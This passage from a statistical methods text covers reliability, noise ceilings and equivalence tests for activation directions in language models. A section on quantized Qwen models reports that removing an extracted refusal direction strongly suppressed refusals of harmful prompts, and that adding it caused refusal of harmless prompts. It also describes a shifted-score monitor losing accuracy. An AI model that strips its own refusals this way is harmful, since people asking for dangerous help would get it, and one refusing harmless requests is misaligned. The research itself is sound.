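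$$\frac{\sqrt{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}}{\sum_j \lambda_j} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}}} ,$$

where $d_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of dimensions from the discussion of Spearman's premises.

With equal variances, this standard deviation is $1/\sqrt d$. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives it for text embeddings with 768 coordinates, where it is 0.036, and uses three standard deviations, 0.108, as the threshold for significance. According to *Axis Tour* (2024), the $1/\sqrt d$ rule holds when the coordinates are independent and no single coordinate dominates the inner product. Activations often break the second condition. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (Basavaraj and Kumar, 2026) cites Timkey and van Schijndel's finding that a few high-variance coordinates dominate the cosines between language-model representations.

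In the earlier example with 4,096 coordinates, where ten directions carried half the noise, the effective dimension was only 40. The cosine between two halves of pure noise would then have a standard deviation of 0.16 instead of 0.016, and a split-half cosine of 0.3 would not be unusual.

Averaging over all splits reduces the standard deviation only to about $0.7/\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}}$, because the splits reuse the same pairs. If the data are pure noise, adding prompts doesn't reduce it either, because the inner product and the squared lengths shrink by the same factor. The cosine therefore varies as much with five thousand pairs as with fifty. Extra prompts help only if there is a signal, in which case $r$ rises above this scatter.

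The similarly named *effective rank* in *Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (2026) is a different measure, the exponential of the entropy of the variances after dividing them by their sum. For the example with 4,096 coordinates it is about 400, which would give a standard deviation of 0.05. This is too low because the scatter depends on the sum of the squared variances, and small variances count for much more in an entropy than in a sum of squares.

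Estimating $d_{\text{eff}}$ from a small sample is also difficult. The sample covariance matrix of $n$ pairs has at most $n-1$ nonzero eigenvalues, so the direct estimate can't exceed $n-1$. For roughly normal errors, the estimate of $1/d_{\text{eff}}$ is too large by about $1/(n-1)$. With fifty pairs, a true effective dimension of 400 would be estimated as about 44. Subtracting $1/(n-1)$ removes this bias, but the result remains imprecise.

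The Yoruba result for E2B gives a rough idea of the values to expect. If its agreement of 0.101 is mostly noise, the jackknife overstates the standard error by a factor of about 1.5, because leaving out one of the fifteen topics removes all of its products with the others. Even with this overstatement, noise spread evenly over 1,000 coordinates would give a jackknife standard error of about 0.03, whereas Said and colleagues' interval implies 0.094. That corresponds to an effective dimension of about 130, or more if a weak signal accounts for part of the 0.094.

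### Negative agreement

When Said and colleagues divided their topics between layer selection and measurement in twenty different ways, the agreement for Yoruba in E2B ranged from −0.117 to 0.275. Five of the eight Yoruba combinations of model and token position had a negative agreement in at least one division, but none of the English or Hausa combinations did. One would expect this of weak directions, since pure noise gives a negative agreement about half the time, and a direction with an expected agreement of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.09 does so about one time in eight.

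A slightly negative agreement means that the data don't show a reproducible direction, not that the halves point in opposite directions. A value far below zero suggests a mistake, such as subtracting the average of all the pairs before splitting them. This makes the two halves exact opposites, so every split gives −1.

The Spearman-Brown formula turns a negative $r$ into a negative reliability, which has no real square root. But the product of two negative reliabilities is positive, so a program that takes the square root of the product can return a meaningless ceiling. If both values of $r$ are −0.1, it returns 0.22. The researcher should check the sign of each reliability before multiplying them.

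Said and colleagues leave the ceiling undefined when a reliability is negative. This happened in E4B with human translations into Yoruba, when they averaged activations over all tokens. The translated messages had an agreement of −0.053, and the cosine between their direction and the native one was 0.080, with an interval from −0.831 to 0.990.

An agreement just above zero is more likely to mislead. For human translations into Yoruba in E2B, at the final token, the agreement was 0.019, so the ceiling was defined, at 0.082. Dividing the observed cosine of 0.058 by this ceiling gives a corrected cosine of 0.71, almost the same as the 0.70 for machine translation into Hausa in E4B. But Said and colleagues could not compute an interval for the Yoruba ceiling, because for at least one topic, leaving it out makes a reliability negative. We therefore can't use the 0.71 to judge how similar the two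 directions are.

Other researchers set the ceiling to zero when the two halves correlate negatively. Bayet, Zinszer and colleagues (2020) did this in *Temporal dynamics of visual representations in the infant brain*, using EEG recordings from ten infants and eight adults who looked at eight pictures of animals and body parts. They estimated a ceiling for each group from 100 random splits of its participants.

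Setting negative values to zero makes weak ceilings too high on average because, as Maier and colleagues explain, it raises the estimates that chance has made too low but doesn't lower those that chance has made too high. Suppose a direction has no signal and its noise has an effective dimension of 100, so that a single split's cosine has a standard deviation of 0.1. Setting the negative splits to zero, converting every split to a ceiling and then averaging gives about 0.18, though the true ceiling is zero. Maier and colleagues recommend averaging the splits first and applying the zero limit just before the square root, which lowers the figure to about 0.15. Across many directions, discarding the undefined ceilings is worse, because the remaining ones would average about 0.30 in this example.

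Maier and colleagues show that the bias of a ceiling shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ for strong signals, where $T$ is the number of stimuli or time points, but is of the order of $T^{-1/4}$ for weak signals and small $T$. They found a similar contrast in scans of people watching a television episode. The estimates settled at close to the $1/T$ rate in the primary visual cortex, where the signal was strong, and more slowly in the inferior temporal cortex, where it was weaker. For directions, the effective dimension takes the place of $T$, so in the example without signal, raising it from 100 to 1,600 would only halve the bias.

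Bayet and colleagues guarded against this bias by comparing their ceilings with 10,000 others, computed after scrambling one of the two RDMs in each split. Setting negative values to zero raises the scrambled ceilings too, so a real ceiling counts as above chance only if it exceeds that inflated level.

A researcher can run a similar test on a direction by tossing a coin for each topic and, if it comes up heads, reversing the sign of every difference $\Delta_i$ in that topic. This removes any consistent direction but keeps the noise. She then recalculates $r$ over all the splits with the same reversals, and repeats the procedure a thousand times with new coin tosses. If her real $r$ lies well inside the resulting range, there is no reproducible direction to correct for. Scrambling the coordinates instead would give a range that is far too narrow, with a scatter of about $1/\sqrt d$ however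 unevenly the noise is distributed.

### Subtracting instead of dividing

Neuroscientists had the same problem when they tried to remove noise from correlation distances. *Multivariate pattern analysis for MEG* (Guggenmos, Sterzer and Cichy, 2018) compares ways of measuring how different two patterns of brain activity are. MEG, or magnetoencephalography, records the magnetic fields that brain activity produces outside the head. Participants had viewed 92 pictures of objects in two sessions, and the pattern for each picture at each moment was a list of 306 numbers, one from each sensor.

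Write $a_1, a_2$ for two independent estimates of the pattern for one picture and $b_1, b_2$ for another. Their cross-validated correlation distance is

$$d = 1 - \frac{\tfrac12\left[\operatorname{cov}(a_1,b_2)+\operatorname{cov}(a_2,b_1)\right]}{\sqrt{\operatorname{cov}(a_1,a_2)\,\operatorname{cov}(b_1,b_2)}} .$$

The fraction in the distance formula is the corrected cosine from cross-half products, with covariances in place of inner products. The covariances under the square root can be very small or negative, which makes the distance very large or undefined. Guggenmos and colleagues therefore set minimum values for these covariances and for the whole denominator. They also limited the distance to between 0 and 2, which is equivalent to clipping the corrected correlation at −1 and 1.

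Caplette and Lippé (2026), in *Improved cross-validated distances for multivariate pattern analysis*, propose subtracting instead. In terms of cosines, their distance is

$$D = \frac{\cos(a_1,a_2)+\cos(b_1,b_2)}{2} - \frac{\cos(a_1,b_1)+\cos(a_1,b_2)+\cos(a_2,b_1)+\cos(a_2,b_2)}{4} .$$

This is the average agreement within each direction minus the average agreement between them. They use Pearson correlations, but the algebra is the same. $D$ has no root or denominator, so it is defined for any data and needs no minimum values.

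Caplette and Lippé tested both distances on the same MEG recordings, measuring how well the distances from one session matched those from the other. The distance of Guggenmos and colleagues was slightly more reliable, though the difference was significant at only one time point. Much of its reliability came from clipping. When the pictures produced very different patterns, many of the unclipped distances exceeded 2. Clipping set these to exactly 2 in both sessions, so the values matched perfectly even though they were wrong. Without clipping, its reliability fell sharply, and the subtractive distance was more reliable at most time points.

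High reliability wouldn't prove that the distances are correct, so the study also used simulations with known true distances. The simulated data had patterns for 92 conditions and 306 sensors, a strong component common to all conditions, and varying amounts of noise, with 500 simulations at each noise level. The subtractive distance was closer to the true distance than the other measure was, with or without clipping.

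The drawback of subtraction is that it doesn't recover the true cosine. Two half-sample estimates of different directions have an expected cosine of $\cos\theta\sqrt{r_A r_B}$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[D] \approx \frac{r_A + r_B}{2} - \cos\theta\,\sqrt{r_A r_B} .$$

If both agreements equal $r$, the expected $D$ is $r(1-\cos\theta)$. It is 0.1 for two directions at right angles with an agreement of 0.1, and also for two directions with a true cosine of 0.8 and an agreement of 0.5, so $D$ alone is not enough to tell these cases apart.

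Unequal reliability is a further problem because it gives identical directions a positive expected $D$, equal to $\tfrac12(\sqrt{r_A}-\sqrt{r_B})^2$. In E2B, where the agreement is 0.852 for English and 0.101 for Yoruba, a shared sentiment direction would give a $D$ of 0.18. Caplette and Lippé acknowledge that cross-validation can't fully remove the bias from a correlation distance, and that removing it fully requires a model of the signal and the noise.

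This also affects how to interpret one claimed advantage of $D$. After a picture appears, the brain's responses to different pictures become easier to tell apart. An ordinary correlation distance falls from near 1 during this time, whereas $D$ rises from near zero, which looks more sensible. But before the picture appears there is no signal, so $r$ is zero and $D$ must be near zero. Its later rise may come from growing reliability as well as from growing differences between the patterns.

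Using all four cosines between $a$ and $b$ makes $D$ less variable than using two, but the four include the same-half cosines $\cos(a_1,b_1)$ and $\cos(a_2,b_2)$. Caplette and Lippé justify including them by the random order of the stimuli, which keeps the noise in different conditions independent. If the two directions share prompts and the researcher has split those prompts the same way for both, she should leave these two cosines out, as in the cross-half correction.

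Guggenmos and colleagues recommend a different default, the cross-validated Euclidean distance, which for directions is $(a_1-b_1)\cdot(a_2-b_2)$. Like the cross-validated distances described earlier, it is right on average at any reliability, but it depends on the vectors' lengths. A steering vector twice as long as the prompt's shift would have a nonzero distance from it even if both pointed the same way.

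### Cut-offs for reliability

Basavaraj and Kumar propose a simple rule for when to stop correcting, in a study of attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another. They removed one component of each head's output, one head at a time, and measured how much worse the model predicted text on two sets of 64 documents. Then they correlated the effects from the two sets. They call the effect reliable if this correlation is at least 0.6, attenuated if it is between 0.3 and 0.6, and unresolvable below 0.3. They add that a small correlation between an unresolvable effect and another quantity is not evidence that the two are unrelated.

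The split-half correlation was 0.795 in GPT-2, 0.531 in Pythia-410M and 0.419 in Pythia-160M. In Pythia-160M, the effect of the removal correlated at 0.149 with a geometric property of the heads. Dividing by 0.645, the square root of the product of the two split-half correlations, gives 0.231. Basavaraj and Kumar warn that this value is only a diagnostic, because it divides a correlation computed from both halves together by a number that describes half-samples. The Spearman-Brown step would raise the divisor to 0.767 and lower the result to 0.19.

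For the twelve final-token results on native messages, the same cut-offs would class six as reliable, four as attenuated and two, both Yoruba, as unresolvable. But the rule doesn't account for uncertainty in $r$. Hausa in the 12B model falls just short of reliable at 0.598, but its interval, from 0.462 to 0.734, extends into the reliable range. Requiring only that the interval exclude zero would be too lenient, because Yoruba in the 12B model would pass with a lower end of 0.008, even though the correction multiplies its cosine by almost 8.

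A better rule limits the relative error. For each direction to contribute no more than 10%, $r(1+r)$ must be at least five times the standard error of $r$. With a standard error of 0.09, which is typical of the Yoruba results, the agreement $r$ must be at least 0.34. With a standard error of 0.04, 0.17 is enough. Directions whose agreement came out high by luck are more likely to pass any such rule, so the ceilings of those that barely pass will tend to be too high.

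For a direction that fails, she can estimate how much more data it needs, because $r/(1-r)$ grows in proportion to the number of topics. Raising the agreement for Yoruba in E2B from 0.101 to 0.3 would take about 57 topics instead of 15, and raising it to 0.6 would take about 200. These estimates are uncertain because $r$ is uncertain. If the true agreement is at the upper end of its interval, 52 topics would be enough to reach 0.6, but if it is zero, adding topics would not help.

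### Intervals that recompute every quantity

Said and colleagues compute their jackknife intervals by leaving out one whole topic at a time. Leaving out single pairs would treat the sixty pairs as independent, and if the four pairs in each topic had the same error, the standard error would be too small by a factor of two.

Recomputing the ceiling together with the cosine can greatly reduce the estimated uncertainty in the difference between them. For machine translation into Yoruba in E4B, with activations averaged over all tokens, the cosine is uncertain by ±0.40 and the ceiling by ±0.38. If their errors were independent, the difference would be uncertain by ±0.55. Said and colleagues found only ±0.22, because the topics that raise the cosine also tend to raise the ceiling.

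The bootstrap, another common method, is risky here. It repeatedly draws fifteen topics at random from the original fifteen, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result each time. If copies of one topic land in both halves of a split, the halves share that topic's error, which inflates their agreement. For pure noise, the bootstrapped agreements would centre on about a third instead of zero. For an agreement of 0.101 they would centre on about 0.4, and for 0.762 on about 0.80. Keeping all copies of a topic in one half removes the shared error but makes the halves noisier than the real ones. Said and colleagues use the bootstrap only for the accuracy of classifiers they have already trained, where repeated topics don't cause this problem.

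Leaving out topics and recalculating the corrected cosine works well when both reliabilities are high. At low reliability, some of the recalculated values can be huge because the ceiling in the denominator is near zero. The researcher can avoid the division with Fieller's method. For each candidate value $\rho$ of the true cosine, she multiplies the ceiling by $\rho$ and subtracts the observed cosine, then repeats the calculation leaving out one topic at a time to get a 95% interval. If the interval includes zero, she keeps $\rho$. The values she keeps between −1 and 1 form the interval for the true cosine. With $\rho = 1$, the calculation gives the ceiling minus the cosine, the difference that Said and colleagues report. When the ceiling and the cosine are both indistinguishable from zero, she may have to keep every value from −1 to 1.

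Even this method needs a ceiling for each set of topics that remains after one is left out. In three of Said and colleagues' fifteen comparisons with human translations, all three involving Yoruba, a reliability was negative either with all topics included or after one was left out. A researcher can then still report the raw cosine and both agreements with their intervals, but has no basis for a corrected cosine.

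## Testing whether two directions differ, and what agreement does not show

Even when two true directions are identical, the observed cosine will fall somewhat above or below the noise ceiling by chance. A shortfall is therefore evidence of a real difference only if it exceeds the combined uncertainty of the cosine and the ceiling.

### Same direction, different noise

The hypothesis to test is that the true directions point the same way, so $\cos\theta = 1$, while their lengths and the noise in their estimates may differ. Psychologists have long tested the equivalent hypothesis for test scores. *A Significance Test for the Hypothesis That Two Variables Measure the Same* (Lord, 1956) derived a likelihood-ratio test of whether two variables correlate perfectly after correction for attenuation. *On Kristof’s Test for a Linear Relation between True Scores* (Healy, 1979) showed that several ad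 hoc tests of this hypothesis are also likelihood-ratio tests. These tests compare how well the data fit with and without the hypothesis, so they require a model of the errors' distribution. For activations, the leave-one-topic-out interval for the gap between the ceiling and the observed cosine is easier to use and requires no such model. If the 95% interval lies entirely above zero and the correction's premises hold, the researcher can conclude that the directions differ.

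Whether a gap is evidence that two directions differ depends on its uncertainty as well as its size. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, Said and colleagues found a gap of 0.271 between native Yoruba and its machine translation, with activations averaged over all tokens. Its interval runs from 0.014 to 0.528, which excludes zero. The gap between native Hausa and its human translation at the final token was nearly the same, 0.269, but its interval runs from −0.119 to 0.656, so chance could explain it.

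Checking whether the separate intervals for the cosine and the ceiling overlap cannot replace this test, because two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the estimates is well established, especially if the estimates tend to rise and fall together. In the Yoruba comparison, the intervals overlap, since the cosine's ends at 0.466 and the ceiling's begins at 0.301, but the gap is significant.

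Across all models and both ways of reading the activations, the gap's interval excludes zero in seven of fifteen comparisons with machine translation, and in none of the twelve comparisons with human translation that have an interval. Said and colleagues do not adjust for the number of comparisons. On average, chance alone would put fewer than one of the 27 intervals entirely above zero, so chance is unlikely to explain all seven. But the comparisons reuse the same messages, so an unusual set of topics could affect many of them at once.

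### Showing that two directions are the same

None of the twelve tests found a difference between native writing and human translation, but that doesn't show that the directions are the same. Very noisy data would give the same result. A claim of sameness requires an *equivalence test*, which starts from the hypothesis that the difference is large enough to matter.

*Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) describes the standard method for comparing training runs. Before the experiment begins, the experimenter must choose a margin $\delta$, the smallest difference that would matter. Two one-sided tests, one for each direction, then check whether the data rule out a difference of $\delta$ or more. At the 5% level, both tests succeed exactly when the 90% interval for the difference lies between $-\delta$ and $\delta$.

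For directions, only one side matters because the true cosine can't exceed 1. The researcher chooses the lowest true cosine that she would still accept as "the same", and checks whether the lower end of the 90% interval is above it. With a limit of 0.9, the possible results are:

| Interval for the true cosine | Do the directions differ? | Are they the same within the margin? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 to 0.85 | Yes | No |
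| 0.85 to 0.95 | Yes | Unclear |
| 0.92 to 0.97 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.93 to 1.06 | Not shown | Yes |
| 0.60 to 1.10 | Not shown | Unclear |

The limit should apply to the corrected cosine, not to the raw gap between the ceiling and the measured cosine. A raw gap of 0.05 means a corrected cosine of 0.94 when the ceiling is 0.9, but only 0.83 when the ceiling is 0.3. Two directions that are pure noise could easily pass a test on the raw gap, because their cosine and ceiling would both be close to zero.

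The intervals published by Said and colleagues are enough to apply Fieller's method approximately. Two of their comparisons in Gemma 4 E4B found no significant gap. For machine-translated Hausa, with activations averaged over all tokens, the data exclude true cosines below about 0.79, which limits the angle between the directions to about 38 degrees. For human-translated Hausa, at the final token, they exclude only cosines below about 0.08, so the angle could be as large as about 85 degrees. Even the 38-degree limit may be too low, because errors from shared topics can raise the estimated cosine.

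Neither comparison would pass with a limit of 0.9. If the true directions were identical and the ceiling were 0.73, as in the machine-translation comparison, a standard error of about 0.03 would give an 80% chance of passing. The standard error was close to 0.05 with 15 topics, and reducing it to 0.03 would take roughly 40.

The margin should depend on how the direction will be used. A steering vector with a true cosine of 0.9 to the intended direction moves the activation by 90% of the vector's length along that direction and 44% of its length perpendicular to it. At a cosine of 0.99, the perpendicular part is still 14%. Whether that matters depends on how the perpendicular part affects the model's output.

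*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) sets its equivalence margin less directly. It compares a linear probe with a small neural-network probe in ten models and counts them as equivalent if the average difference in their scores lies within ±0.03. This margin is twice a measured tolerance of 0.015 for how much scores vary among a model's best layers, so it is based on data, though not on the difference being tested.

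An equivalence test is uninformative if the margin is chosen after seeing the difference, because some margin will always be wide enough to pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin that each of its results would pass, and treats it as a bound on the size of the effect, not as proof of equivalence. One of its estimates is 0.214 standard deviations, with a bound of 0.344. Another is nearer zero, at −0.082, but is weaker evidence for a small effect because its bound is 0.427. The paper calls that result inconclusive.

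### A refusal direction in quantized models

Developers who extract a refusal direction from the original model and use it in a quantized copy need to know whether the direction has changed. Varshney tested this on simulated 8-bit and 4-bit copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using the same 89 harmful and 89 harmless prompts for every version.

| | 8-bit copy | 4-bit copy |
|---|---|---|
| Relative error in the weights | 0.6% | 10.7% |
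| Cosine with the full-precision direction | 0.9999 | 0.9647 |
| Split-half agreement within the copy | 0.9827 | 0.9803 |
| Split-half agreement within the original | 0.9825 | 0.9825 |
| Varshney's verdict | No movement detected | Rotation |

Under Varshney's rule, a direction counts as rotated if its cosine with the original is more than two standard deviations below the agreement within the quantized copy. At 4 bits, that agreement was 0.9803, with a standard deviation of 0.0052 over 200 splits, so the threshold is 0.9803 − 0.0104 = 0.9699. The cosine with the original was 0.9647, so the direction counts as rotated.

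To see why each copy needs its own reference, write the quantized activation for a prompt $x$ as

$$h_q(x) = h(x) + D(x).$$

If $D$ is the same for all prompts, it cancels in the difference in means. If its average differs between harmful and harmless prompts, the true direction changes. But $D$ also varies from prompt to prompt within each class, which makes the direction estimated from the copy noisier. A noisier estimate has a lower cosine with the original even if the true direction hasn't changed. Agreement measured only in the original model would not reflect this extra noise.

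The 4-bit copy had little extra noise. Agreement fell from 0.9825 to 0.9803, which means the noise was about 13% larger relative to the signal. If agreement within the copy had fallen to 0.96, a cosine of 0.9647 would not have been evidence of rotation under Varshney's rule.

When both versions of the model read the same prompts, most of the error from the choice of prompts is common to both directions and doesn't lower their cosine. Split-half agreement, however, reflects that error in full. It is also lower than the full-sample ceiling, which is the right value for this comparison. Both effects make the rule's threshold too low, so a cosine below it is stronger evidence of a difference than the rule implies, and the rule can miss a small rotation.

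We estimate that the 4-bit direction rotated by roughly 13 to 15 degrees, ignoring sampling error in the cosine. If the two estimates shared no error, their ceiling would be 0.991 and the corrected cosine 0.974, an angle of about 13 degrees. If they shared all their error, the angle would be about 15 degrees. A vector along the old direction would still have a component along the new one equal to about 97% of its length.

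For the 8-bit copy, Varshney reports only that the test detected no movement, and recommends an equivalence test with a margin set in advance before claiming that quantization preserves a direction. The cosine of 0.9999 is much stronger evidence that the direction barely moved than "within noise" suggests, because both estimates use the same prompts, which makes small changes easy to detect. If the estimates share almost all of their error, the 0.8-degree angle between them is close to the actual movement.

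A paired test would use this advantage to check whether quantization rotated the direction. The researcher splits the prompts into halves and, within each half, subtracts the original model's direction from the quantized model's without rescaling either. She then removes the part of each difference that lies along the original direction, since that part affects only the length. The halves share no prompts, so their noise is independent, and the inner product of the two remaining differences averages zero unless the true direction rotated. This test needs neither a noise ceiling nor a model of how quantization adds noise.

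### Two costs in a clinical model

The diabetes study by Liu and colleagues also compares a cosine with split-half agreement. The cosine is between the direction for a higher cost of missed cases and the direction for a higher cost of false alarms. The study uses five-fold cross-validation on 768 patients, so each pair of directions comes from about 614 of them.

Liu and colleagues compute the ceiling by dividing those 614 patients in half, estimating the same direction in each half and taking the cosine between the two estimates. This ceiling is too low because it uses directions estimated from half the patients, while the cosine between the two costs uses directions estimated from all 614. The ceilings appear only as dashed lines in plots, without numerical values. If a line were at 0.95, for example, the correct full-sample ceiling would be 0.974.

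The same patients also appear on both sides of the comparison, so a patient whose activations respond unusually to large numbers probably affects both directions. This shared error raises the cosine. Both problems make the two directions look more alike than they are, so the fall to about 0.8 in the later layers of Llama-3.1-70B is good evidence of a real difference, even though the study gives no interval for the gap. The finding that the directions are "indistinguishable" in the first 30 layers is weaker, because a low ceiling could hide a small difference and the study did not run an equivalence test.

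Liu and colleagues' second test does not use the ceiling. They subtract one unit-length direction from the other and project the held-out patients' activations onto the difference. If the two directions are the same, the difference is mostly noise and can't rank those activations. If they differ, the projection should rank the higher cost above the lower one for missed cases and below it for false alarms. The rankings have to be opposite because any remainder of the common direction would rank both in the same order. Such differences appeared around layer 31, where the cosine also began to fall.

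The two directions still had much in common, although a correct response to the costs would make them roughly opposite. Their shared component accounted for 68% to 94% of the response. When Liu and colleagues applied the direction for one cost to the other, it never reversed the ranking.

### A stable estimate of the wrong thing

Psychologists distinguish a test's *reliability*, how consistently it gives the same result, from its *validity*, whether it measures what it should. A bathroom scale that always shows three kilograms too much is reliable but not valid. Split-half agreement measures only a direction's reliability.

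Said and colleagues found an extreme example in Yoruba text processed by AfroLlama, with activations averaged over all tokens. At layer 2, the supposed sentiment direction had an agreement of 0.943 on the ten topics used to choose a layer. They also computed a message-length direction by averaging the activations of the two messages in each pair, then subtracting the average for short pairs from the average for long pairs. The absolute cosine between the two directions was 0.997, so the part of the sentiment vector perpendicular to the message-length direction has at most 8% of the vector's norm.

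This can happen if the pleased messages are consistently longer or shorter than the annoyed ones, because the effect of length then counts as signal. If length affects the activations at that layer much more than sentiment does, the estimate will be stable but will reflect length almost entirely.

Averaging over tokens may add to the effect. The average includes the special marker at the start of the text, where the activation is much larger than elsewhere in many language models. The marker has a weight of one tenth in a ten-token message and one twentieth in a twenty-token message, so the average would change with length regardless of content. Said and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

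The limit of 0.15 on the overlap with length left no usable layer for this combination. With a limit of 0.20, layer 32 qualified, with an agreement of 0.385. Without any limit, layer 2 would have been chosen because it had the highest agreement. Changing the limit between 0.10 and 0.25 changed which layer was chosen, or whether any layer qualified, in eight of 24 combinations.

Noise makes this check easier to pass because it shrinks the overlap, which is a cosine between estimated directions. The Yoruba sentiment direction in the smallest Gemma model has a reliability of 0.18, so its expected cosine with even a noise-free length direction is at most 0.43. An observed overlap of 0.15 would then correspond to a true overlap of 0.35. A better check divides the overlap by its ceiling. Matching message lengths within each pair is better still, because it removes the length difference that causes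 the problem. Neither step helps with punctuation, topic or any other feature the researcher hasn't considered.

### Accurate probes with unstable directions

A model can have information about sentiment even when split-half agreement is low. For Yoruba in the smallest Gemma model, the agreement at the final token was 0.101. Yet a linear probe trained at that layer on 40 pairs classified messages on fifteen other topics with an accuracy of 0.625 (interval 0.542 to 0.717), compared with 0.5 for chance. Said and colleagues also trained probes on separate halves of those fifteen topics, and the agreement between the probes' weights was −0.016.

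Agreement depends on the total noise over all dimensions, whereas classification depends only on the noise along one line. If the true difference has length 1, the agreement of 0.101 implies that a single pair's noise has a squared length of about 270. A direction estimated from 40 pairs then has a squared error of 6.75 and a cosine of only 0.36 with the true direction, and two such estimates would have a cosine of about 0.13. When a new pair is projected onto one of these estimates, the signal contributes 0.36 on average. If the noise is spread evenly over 1,000 dimensions, its standard deviation along this line is $\sqrt{270/1000}$, or 0.52, so the projection has the right sign about 76% of the time.

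If the noise were spread over only 130 dimensions, roughly the effective dimension estimated earlier for these data, the figure would be 60%. These percentages are accuracies for picking the pleased message from a pair using a difference in means, so they aren't predictions for the probe, but they show that two nearly perpendicular directions can both classify better than chance.

Said and colleagues suggest two further explanations, which their design doesn't test. Different topics may contain different clues to sentiment, and several different boundaries may separate the same messages. In either case, the probe's accuracy shows that some information about sentiment is present but doesn't identify a single direction.

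Probes can also separate concepts whose average directions nearly coincide. In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, the directions for angry and surprised speech had a corrected cosine of about 0.96, but a probe at the same layer still distinguished the two emotions in new speakers with 0.875 accuracy. Each direction runs from neutral speech to an emotion, so a large change that both emotions share can dominate the cosine. Two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.96 still differ by a vector of length 0.28, and that difference may be enough for classification if it is consistent.

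### From similar directions to similar behaviour

If the researcher's system prompt and steering vector have a corrected cosine of 1, their average effects would point the same way with unlimited prompts of the kinds she used. Even so, adding the system prompt's shift and adding the steering vector may not change the model's behaviour equally.

The corrected cosine describes noise-free directions, but both estimates contain noise. With a reliability of 0.75, each estimate has a cosine of 0.87 with its true direction, so its component perpendicular to that direction is half as long as the whole vector. Steering along a random perpendicular direction may have little effect on behaviour. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) found that random directions changed behaviour scores by only about 0.007 on a four-point scale. But estimation errors differ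 from random directions because they are larger along the directions in which the activations vary most.

An average also doesn't show how much the effect varies between prompts. Braun measures this variation with the cosine between the steering vector and each pair's activation difference. For fifty questions and a reliability of 0.75, this cosine would typically be 0.27, an angle of 74 degrees. The system prompt may therefore shift the activation quite differently for each question, while the steering vector adds the same shift every time. The average doesn't depend on how formal and casual sentences are paired, so datasets with very different individual effects can give the same vector.

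Two directions can have a high cosine even when the changes they represent affect a model's answers in opposite ways. In the clinical study, the two cost directions in Llama-3.1-70B had a cosine of about 0.8 in the later layers. Yet with the original wording, a higher cost for missed cases raised the log-odds of calling a patient high-risk by 0.713 on average, and a higher cost for false alarms lowered them by 0.244. The answer depends on the activation's inner products with the output vectors for "high" and "low". If the component shared by the two directions has little effect on those products, the components that differ can determine the answer.

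Ong and colleagues tested the link between cosines and behaviour on a larger scale. They steered three models towards 47 to 52 behaviours each, such as thoroughness or refusal, and had another model score the outputs on 67 behaviours. The cosine between two steering directions explained at most 19% of the variation in how steering towards one behaviour affected the other. The best of five alternative measures of similarity explained 23%.

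Noise in the scores can't explain why cosines predict side effects poorly. The effects measured on two separate sets of prompts had rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.86, which suggests that a perfect predictor could explain over 80% of the variation. Part of the problem is that cosine is symmetric, while side effects often are not. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had opposite signs. Because these results come from pairs of different behaviours, they are weak evidence about vectors with a true cosine near 1, but they are a reason not to use a moderate cosine to predict side effects. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) likewise measures the cosine between behaviour directions separately from the effect of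 steering.

Geometry sometimes predicts behaviour. In the speech model, the angry, happy and surprise directions nearly coincide, and steering towards any of them made the voice sound happy more than anything else. An emotion classifier gave speech steered towards anger an average probability of 0.18 for angry and 0.33 for happy. The sad direction was distinct, and steering towards it produced sad speech. But removing half of the component common to the emotions made angry steering work better and surprise steering work worse, which the cosines alone would not have predicted.

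A cosine also doesn't reflect some changes that affect a monitor, a probe that raises an alarm when a score passes a threshold. If quantization adds the same vector to every activation, the difference in means doesn't change, so the cosine is 1, but every score shifts. Varshney simulated such a shift and found that accuracy at the old threshold fell from 73.5% to 55.0%, although the ranking of the examples didn't change.

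The researcher can settle the question about behaviour only by applying the system prompt and the steering vector to new questions and comparing the formality of the answers, again with a margin set beforehand. Varshney ran a similar experiment, with 45,000 scored answers, to see whether refusal directions from the original model still work in quantized copies. Varshney withholds the refusal rates because a simple phrase-matching program labelled the answers and nobody had checked its labels against human judgement, and reports only two broad observations. Removing the direction strongly suppressed refusal of harmful prompts at every precision tested. Adding it in proportion to the activation's length made the model refuse nearly all harmless prompts at a strength of 1, but none at a strength of 4. Neither observation allows a comparison between precisions, so we still don't know how much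 the rotation at 4 bits matters for steering.
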